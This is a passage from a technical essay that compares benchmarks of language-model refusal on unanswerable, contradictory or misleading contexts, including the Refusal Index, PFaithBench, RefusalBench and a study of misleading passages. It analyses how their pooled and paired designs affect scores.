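With these rates, an index of 0.31 on the unanswerable mixture corresponds to a refusal rate of about 46% on the FaithEval half, slightly below the 52% on the closed-book questions.

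This estimate is rough because the two studies it combines prompted the model differently and generated different PreciseWikiQA questions. If it is about right, the fall from 0.52 to 0.31 is roughly what we would expect from a model that chose its closed-book refusals as well as before and refused unanswerable items at about the same rate as closed-book questions.

For the inconsistent mixture, the index of 0.17 corresponds to a refusal rate of about 30%. The prompts may explain why this rate is lower. Ming and colleagues told models to respond "conflict" when the documents disagreed, whereas the first-pass prompts in Pan and colleagues only let the model respond "UNANSWERED" when it is unsure. A model that isn't told to look for conflicts may choose one of the two answers. If the judge counted some reported conflicts as correct answers, that would also affect the index, and the 30% estimate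 would be wrong.

Mistral-Large's index could also have stayed at about 0.5 simply because the model refused unanswerable items much more often than closed-book questions.

### Only one half has a context

The two halves also differ in that every FaithEval item comes with a text, often several paragraphs long, and no PreciseWikiQA question does. A model can therefore tell them apart without reading the text or the question closely.

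A program that refuses every question that comes with a text and answers every question without one would get a Refusal Index of 1, the best possible score. It would refuse only the FaithEval items, where every answer counts as wrong, so no question it refuses can count as right. It would get this score even if it answered most of the PreciseWikiQA questions wrongly, as long as it got some right. The program would be useless in a retrieval system, since it would also refuse every question whose text contained the answer.

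No real model is likely to follow such a rule exactly, but the presence of a text could still raise or lower its refusal rate. A long passage might make one model more cautious, while another might try to extract an answer from any passage. The mixture has no questions with a sound context, so it can't distinguish a reaction to missing evidence from a reaction to having a text at all.

The prompts could add to the difference. The worked examples Pan and colleagues print are closed-book questions, and their templates have a slot for a question but none for a context. They don't specify how they added the FaithEval contexts or whether they kept FaithEval's instruction to use only the context. Without that instruction, it would be reasonable for a model to give an answer it learned in training.

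### If some FaithEval answers count as right

A researcher could avoid the assumption that every answer is wrong by grading against the original answers, as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* does. That paper treats a correct answer to a question with an insufficient context as a possible sign that the model relied on memory. The covariance then also depends on *eF*, the error rate on the FaithEval half:

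covariance = (covariance within PreciseWikiQA + covariance within FaithEval) / 2 + (*rF* − *rP*)(*eF* − *eP*) / 4.

This grading could reverse the effect of refusing more FaithEval items. In an inconsistent item, one of the documents supports the original answer, so a model that picks a document at random would be right about half the time. Suppose *eF* is 0.5, the model's refusals within the FaithEval half are unrelated to its errors, and the PreciseWikiQA figures are the same as in the example above. Phi is then 0.14 if the model refuses 60% of the FaithEval items and 0.20 if it refuses only 20%. Refusing fewer of the contradictory items now gives the higher score because this grading makes them slightly easier than the closed-book questions.

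Counting every answer as wrong gave 0.30 and 0.11 for the same two refusal rates. The missing grading detail could therefore change which of two models scores higher.

### What can be read from the published scores

The most reliable comparison is between one model's scores on the two mixtures. If the model received the same prompt and the same PreciseWikiQA questions in both, and every FaithEval answer counted as wrong, a higher index can only come from a higher refusal rate on the FaithEval half.

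On these assumptions, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large refused more of the unanswerable items than of the inconsistent ones. Gemma-3-12B did the reverse, with an index of 0.12 on the unanswerable mixture and 0.22 on the inconsistent one. Qwen3-32B's scores of 0.24 and 0.27 are too close to tell which kind it refused more of.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the models may refuse closed-book questions at very different rates. Mistral-Large ranks third of the five on PreciseWikiQA but first on both mixtures, which could reflect better recall on FaithEval items, fewer closed-book refusals or both. The mixtures are also two of the eight settings Pan and colleagues used to test whether the index ranks models consistently, so the mixing itself may cause some of the changes in ranking.

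The scores would be much easier to interpret with a few more figures, most importantly the refusal and error rates for each half, including how many forced answers to FaithEval items counted as right. If that number is zero, a table with the PreciseWikiQA index and the refusal recall on FaithEval contains everything a reader needs from the FaithEval half, and the mixture is unnecessary.

Researchers who still want a combined score could test how much it depends on the questions mixed with FaithEval. This is easy with PreciseWikiQA because its pages are divided into ten groups by centrality. Researchers could mix FaithEval first with questions from the least central pages, then with questions from the most central ones. If the models' order changed, the choice of questions would be influencing the ranking. Mixing in questions that come with sound texts would show how much of the score depends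 simply on whether a text is present.

The one-to-one ratio needs checking here, as it does for F1. If *w* is the share of FaithEval items in the mixture and all their answers are wrong, the covariance is (1 − *w*) times the covariance within PreciseWikiQA, plus *w*(1 − *w*)(*rF* − *rP*)(1 − *eP*). In the example with *rF* = 0.2, phi falls from 0.21 at *w* = 0.25 to 0.11 at *w* = 0.5 and 0.04 at *w* = 0.75. The covariance approaches zero as *w* approaches 1. At *w* = 1, every item is unanswerable and the index is undefined.

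## Giving the same question a sound and a flawed context

The simplest way to match answerable and unanswerable questions is to use the same questions for both. The researcher supplies two contexts for each question, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't. The model should answer when given the first and refuse when given the second.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* uses this method in a benchmark called PFaithBench. One question is what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sound context is a passage about private schooling that mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The flawed context is the same passage with "in Massachusetts in 1852" removed.

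Because the question is the same in both versions, a model can't work out when to refuse from the question's topic, wording or difficulty alone. A model that refuses whenever a question looks obscure will refuse both versions of an obscure question, and will be wrong to refuse the sound one. If a model answers the flawed version when it should have refused, the researcher can also check whether it gave the answer that the edit removed.

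Even when the contexts are paired, an edited text may be shorter or vaguer than the original, and a model could learn to refuse texts that look edited. A classifier trained only on the contexts could test for such differences. An edit can also fail by leaving enough evidence to answer the question or by making the text incoherent.

### How PFaithBench makes its pairs

PFaithBench has 3,344 pairs in four sets:

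| Set | Source | How the context loses the answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | An irrelevant passage replaces a necessary one | 1,000 |
| Single-hop | SQuAD | A language model removes or blurs the key information | 762 |
| Original | ConFiQA, true texts | Same as single-hop | 791 |
| Counterfactual | ConFiQA, false texts | Same as single-hop | 791 |

ConFiQA pairs each question with a true text and a text that supports a false answer. PFaithBench treats both texts as sound, because each supports an answer.

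The language model Qwen3-32B rewrote the SQuAD and ConFiQA texts, following nearly the same instructions that GPT-4o received for FaithEval. Two postgraduate students then kept a rewrite only if it no longer contained enough evidence to answer the question. They kept 762 of 1,000 examples from SQuAD and 791 of 1,000 from ConFiQA. PFaithBench describes these retention rates as high, but more than a fifth of the examples from each dataset failed the check.

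All 1,000 multi-hop pairs remained in the benchmark, and some may still be answerable. The passage that names the answer may still be in the context, and 2WikiMultiHopQA includes comparison questions, which a model can often guess. A training experiment suggests how much this matters. Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on answerable examples, answered almost every question, whatever the context. With the flawed contexts, it still correctly answered 52.8% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 12.7% of the SQuAD questions and 1.8% of the counterfactual ones.

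Memory can't help much with the counterfactual questions, because their "right" answers are false. The 1.8% therefore suggests that the rewriting was effective at removing the evidence. The 52.8% probably combines memory, lucky guesses and evidence left in the remaining passages, so some answers scored as missed refusals in the multi-hop set may be reasonable.

### Scoring the pair as a whole

Under the prompt, each model must use only the supplied contexts and respond "I don't know" if they are insufficient. An LLM judge labels each response as correct, wrong or a refusal. *Strict Faithfulness Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly with the sound context and refuses with the flawed one. *Decision Faithfulness Accuracy* is the share in which it gives any answer, right or wrong, with the sound context and refuses with the flawed one.

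A model that always refuses or always answers scores zero on both measures. A model that refuses at random can score at most 25% on the lenient measure, by refusing half the time. Llama 3.2 1B scored 23.3% on that measure.

Pair scores can distinguish models that have the same average scores. Suppose models C and D each receive 100 questions, once with a sound context and once with a flawed one. Each model answers 70 correctly with the sound context and refuses 70 with the flawed one.

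| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 70 | 40 |
| Only the sound version right | 0 | 30 |
| Only the flawed version right | 0 | 30 |
| Neither right | 30 | 0 |
| **Correct answers** | **70** | **70** |
| **Correct refusals** | **70** | **70** |

Both models have an average score of 70%, but C handles both versions correctly in 70 pairs and D in only 40. On 30 questions, D answers whether or not the text contains the answer. On another 30, it declines to answer the flawed version but fails to answer the sound one correctly.

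The published results cover 39 configurations of 27 models, because the researchers tested the Qwen models with and without their built-in reasoning. Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning had the highest strict score, an average of 64.4% over the four sets. Missed refusals were more common than false refusals in 34 configurations by the published averages, though the paper counts 35. Olmo 3 7B was the clearest exception, with 12.2% missed refusals and 48.4% false ones.

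Built-in reasoning often made models answer questions they should have refused, as in AbstentionBench. It raised Qwen3.6 27B's missed refusal rate from 27.9% to 56.6%, but lowered Qwen3.5 9B's from 32.1% to 17.3%.

The pair score adds less to these results than the example of C and D might suggest. The next table shows scores for the SQuAD questions. Its last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the pair score we would expect if a model's success with one context were unrelated to its success with the other.

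| Model | Correct answers (%) | Refusal recall (%) | Pairs wholly right (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1 | 80.1 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 90.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 95.8 | 45.5 | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 37.4 | 93.3 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 6.7 | 10.4 |

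Except for the smallest model, the pair scores are within about a point of the expected values. The researchers interpret the lower pair scores as a sign that models that handle each context well separately may not handle both well for the same question. However, pair scores would be lower even if the two skills were unrelated, because a model has to succeed twice. The models also chose their words with some randomness, which weakens any link between the two responses. For most of these models, the correct answer rate and the refusal recall contain nearly all the information in the pair score. The shared questions are still useful because they make those two rates comparable.

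The researchers also link missed refusals to memory, since every model sometimes gave the removed answer. But that answer made up only about 15% to 41% of missed refusals, averaged by model family. The rest were wrong answers, which could come from faulty memory, guesses or misreadings.

### What models learn from mismatched sources

The best evidence for pairing comes from a training experiment. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on multi-hop questions with sound contexts and SQuAD questions with flawed ones, so a question's source always indicated whether to refuse it. They trained another copy on questions from both sources, giving each question both a sound and a flawed context.

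| Training data | Test questions | Missed refusals (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | Multi-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 |
| Mismatched | SQuAD | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Pairs | Multi-hop | 18.1 | 10.6 |
| Pairs | SQuAD | 13.7 | 7.7 |

The first copy evidently learned to answer multi-hop questions and refuse SQuAD questions. When the researchers reversed the sources, it falsely refused 95.6% of the multi-hop questions. The effect was weaker in some other models, but the version trained on pairs usually had the best pair score.

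A pooled test could easily miss this fault. If a researcher tested the first copy on equal numbers of sound multi-hop questions and flawed SQuAD questions, it would refuse 98.6% of the flawed ones and 2.6% of the sound ones, for a refusal F1 of about 0.98. But its strict scores on complete pairs were only 27.4% for multi-hop questions and 31.5% for SQuAD.

### Graded edits in RefusalBench

RefusalBench makes several altered versions of each question. Muhamed and colleagues built each of its two test sets from 100 answerable questions. For the single-document set, they chose questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly before any alteration, so a later failure is probably due to the alteration. This set's 1,600 items are about 16 versions of each of the 100 questions, so its results are less certain than results from 1,600 unrelated questions would be.

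A catalogue of 176 kinds of edit covers six categories at three intensities, with about ten edits for each combination. Besides contradictions and missing information, the categories are:

- **Ambiguity:** the text or question has several plausible readings, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something that the text contradicts, such as the existence of a company's "Mars division".
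- **Granularity mismatch:** the question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives only two people's salaries.
- **Epistemic mismatch:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their dimensions.

Some edits change the question as well as the context. One edit changes "When did the East India Company take control of India?" to "When did the company take control of India?" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the text. The model should refuse because "the company" could mean either company. Edits also keep any faults in the original pair. Here the original answer was already doubtful, because the answer key gives 1611 as the year the company took control, while the text states only that it "gained a foothold" that year.

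Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro wrote the altered items. All four models then checked each item against seven criteria, including whether the edit followed its instructions and reached the intended intensity. An item needed unanimous approval. In a comparison on the single-document set, GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved over 99% of each model's items, so almost all the rejections came from Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

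Muhamed and colleagues describe the 93.1% pass rate for this set as "human agreement", although only one expert judged the items. In the published version, they compare it favourably with 85.5% and 89.0% for two older datasets, but those figures measure agreement between people. If 93.1% holds for the whole set, about 110 of the 1,600 items are faulty.

RefusalBench measures false refusals only on items with the mildest edits, and missed refusals on items with medium and severe edits. The mild edits probably make false refusals more common, but they give RefusalBench an advantage over PFaithBench. Because the answerable items are edited too, signs of editing don't show which items are answerable.

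The models make different trade-offs between the two errors. In an appendix, Muhamed and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the single-document items it should have answered and failed to refuse 4.3% of those it should have refused. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 17.8% and 21.5%. Subtracting the false refusal rate from refusal recall gives about 33 points for GPT-4o and 61 for o4-mini. GPT-4o catches more of the flawed texts, but o4-mini is better at distinguishing them from usable ones.

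### Refusing for the right reason

RefusalBench's main score, *refusal accuracy*, is stricter than refusal recall. The prompt gives the model a code for each category of defect, and a refusal counts as correct only if the model chooses the right code. Refusal accuracy therefore equals refusal recall multiplied by the share of the model's refusals on flawed contexts that have the right code.

GPT-4o missed 4.3% of refusals, a recall of 95.7%, but it chose the right code for only 54.1% of its correct refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 52%. An appendix also gives its recall as 88.4%, which doesn't match the missed refusal rate and would lower its refusal accuracy to about 48%. Claude 4 Sonnet missed more refusals, about 11%, but had the highest refusal accuracy at 73.0%.

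The study covers more than 30 model variants from 2025 and earlier. Larger models didn't consistently do better, and refusal accuracy in the Qwen 1.5 family stayed below 17% from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (word pieces) for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point.

None of the nine models reached 50% in the multi-document results. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 47.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%, and o4-mini came last with 26.2%. These scores combine two different failures, which the category averages separate. The table shows the percentages for what models did with items they should have refused.

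| Defect | One document: answered | One document: wrong reason | One document: right reason | Several documents: answered | Several documents: wrong reason | Several documents: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50 | 18 | 31 | 32 | 30 | 38 |
| Contradiction | 12 | 5 | 83 | 44 | 14 | 42 |
| Missing information | 12 | 0 | 88 | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| False premise | 4 | 42 | 53 | 12 | 35 | 53 |
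| Granularity mismatch | 6 | 87 | 8 | 53 | 45 | 3 |
| Epistemic mismatch | 10 | 41 | 50 | 33 | 41 | 26 |

With one document, models refused 94% of the granularity mismatches but gave the right reason for only 8%. They usually chose "missing information", which is hard to call a mistake. If a text has two people's salaries but not the city's average income, the average is missing. Either refusal would serve a user equally well. The reason matters more if the system acts on it, for example by searching again when information is missing but asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

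With several documents, the more serious problem is that models answer when they should refuse. They answered 57% of missing-information items, up from 12%, and 44% of contradictions, also up from 12%. Muhamed and colleagues found that irrelevant passages sometimes misled models about what a word meant. In one example, a passage about a charging foul in sport obscured another about credit charges. But the two sets also differ in source and question type, so the number of documents may not explain the whole increase.

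### Small models and misleading passages

An edit can also replace the answer with a false one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing with misleading evidence on the same questions. The study used compressed versions of three small models without further training: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and supplied five passages in one of four conditions:

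- **Supportive:** all five slots hold passages with the evidence, repeated as necessary.
- **Degraded:** three slots hold such passages, and two hold related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related to the question but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a false answer, and the other four lack any answer.

When the question is who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the misleading passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The model should answer in the first two conditions and refuse in the last two. A program could make a clean substitution for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items.

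Setiawan compared three prompts and two added checks. The first check has the model answer the same question from memory, without passages, and returns a refusal if its two answers conflict. The second uses a separate model to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both checks apply only when the model is confident of that answer. The table averages the results over the models and datasets.

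| Method | Answered with misleading passages (%) | Answered with supportive passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of refusing | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Told to refuse if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Comparison with the answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Contradiction check on the passages | 14.0 | 54.7 |

Models told to refuse answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when the passages were misleading. Of the answers given with misleading passages, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the 41.6% answer rate by less than four percentage points. Comparing the passages with memory lowered it much further, but also led models to refuse about half of the questions they had answered correctly with supportive passages.

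Setiawan concludes that the prompts make models check whether the context is sufficient, but not whether it is true. The prompts ask only for the first check, since they tell the model to use only the context. A passage naming Anne Archer contains enough information to answer, and for FaithEval's counterfactual items, repeating such an answer is the correct response. The models also had little basis for rejecting the passages, since they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly from memory. The 41.6% is better evidence that a refusal prompt can't protect a system from false documents than that these models are bad at following instructions.

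With the second prompt, models answered an average of 63% of the misleading Natural Questions items but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Many of the HotpotQA refusals could be responses to missing evidence, because each question needs two passages and the misleading condition includes an altered copy of only one. This would be a simpler explanation than Setiawan's suggestion that a false name disrupts the chain of reasoning in HotpotQA questions.

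Faulty substitutions don't explain the main result, the difference between missing and misleading evidence. In an audit of 200 substitutions, Setiawan judged 26 (13%) to be faulty, and the difference remained after these were removed. However, the questions that allowed a clean substitution were easier than the rest. With supportive passages, exact-match accuracy was 22.6 points higher on the Natural Questions items that allowed one than on those that didn't.

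### Pairing compared with pooling

Pairing takes more work for each usable question. AbstentionBench mostly reused existing datasets and their labels. PFaithBench needed new texts and human checks, and Setiawan's procedure discarded nearly half of its 1,000 questions when it made the misleading passages. A language model can write the edits with little effort, but PFaithBench's rejection rate suggests that people still need to check them.

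Pairing gives better control over the questions, but the scores still depend heavily on how researchers make the flawed context. With an instruction to refuse, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.6% of the flawed multi-hop questions in PFaithBench but only 0.9% of Setiawan's HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. PFaithBench replaces one necessary passage and leaves the rest, while Setiawan removes all the necessary passages and excludes any passage that contains the answer. The prompts and response formats also differed, but a gap this large suggests that refusing is much harder when the context is nearly sufficient.

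Neither method is always more realistic. Pooled datasets can include questions that people really asked, and some of these can't be paired with a sound context. For example, no document can establish which country will host the 2050 Olympics if nobody has decided yet. Edited texts are also tidier than the documents a search returns, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that they chose precise diagnosis over natural errors. But pairs don't have to use edited texts. Setiawan's missing condition uses passages that a retriever ranked highly for the question, much like those a real system would supply after a failed search.

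FaithEval could become a paired benchmark with little work, because the source datasets contain the original texts of its unanswerable items. Ming and colleagues tested models on the originals but didn't report how often a model got both versions of a question right. A researcher would need to match each item with its original and use the same "unknown" instruction for both.

For the inconsistent items, the original document could be the sound context, and the model should report a conflict only when the altered document is also present. The researcher could include the original twice in the sound context, which would keep the lengths similar and prevent a model from detecting a conflict just by counting documents.

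It would also be better to pair FaithEval with these original texts than with PreciseWikiQA in the Refusal Index study, because a program could no longer get a perfect score by refusing every question that comes with a text. The false refusal rate on the original texts would show whether a model with high recall was responding to the missing evidence or just refusing often.
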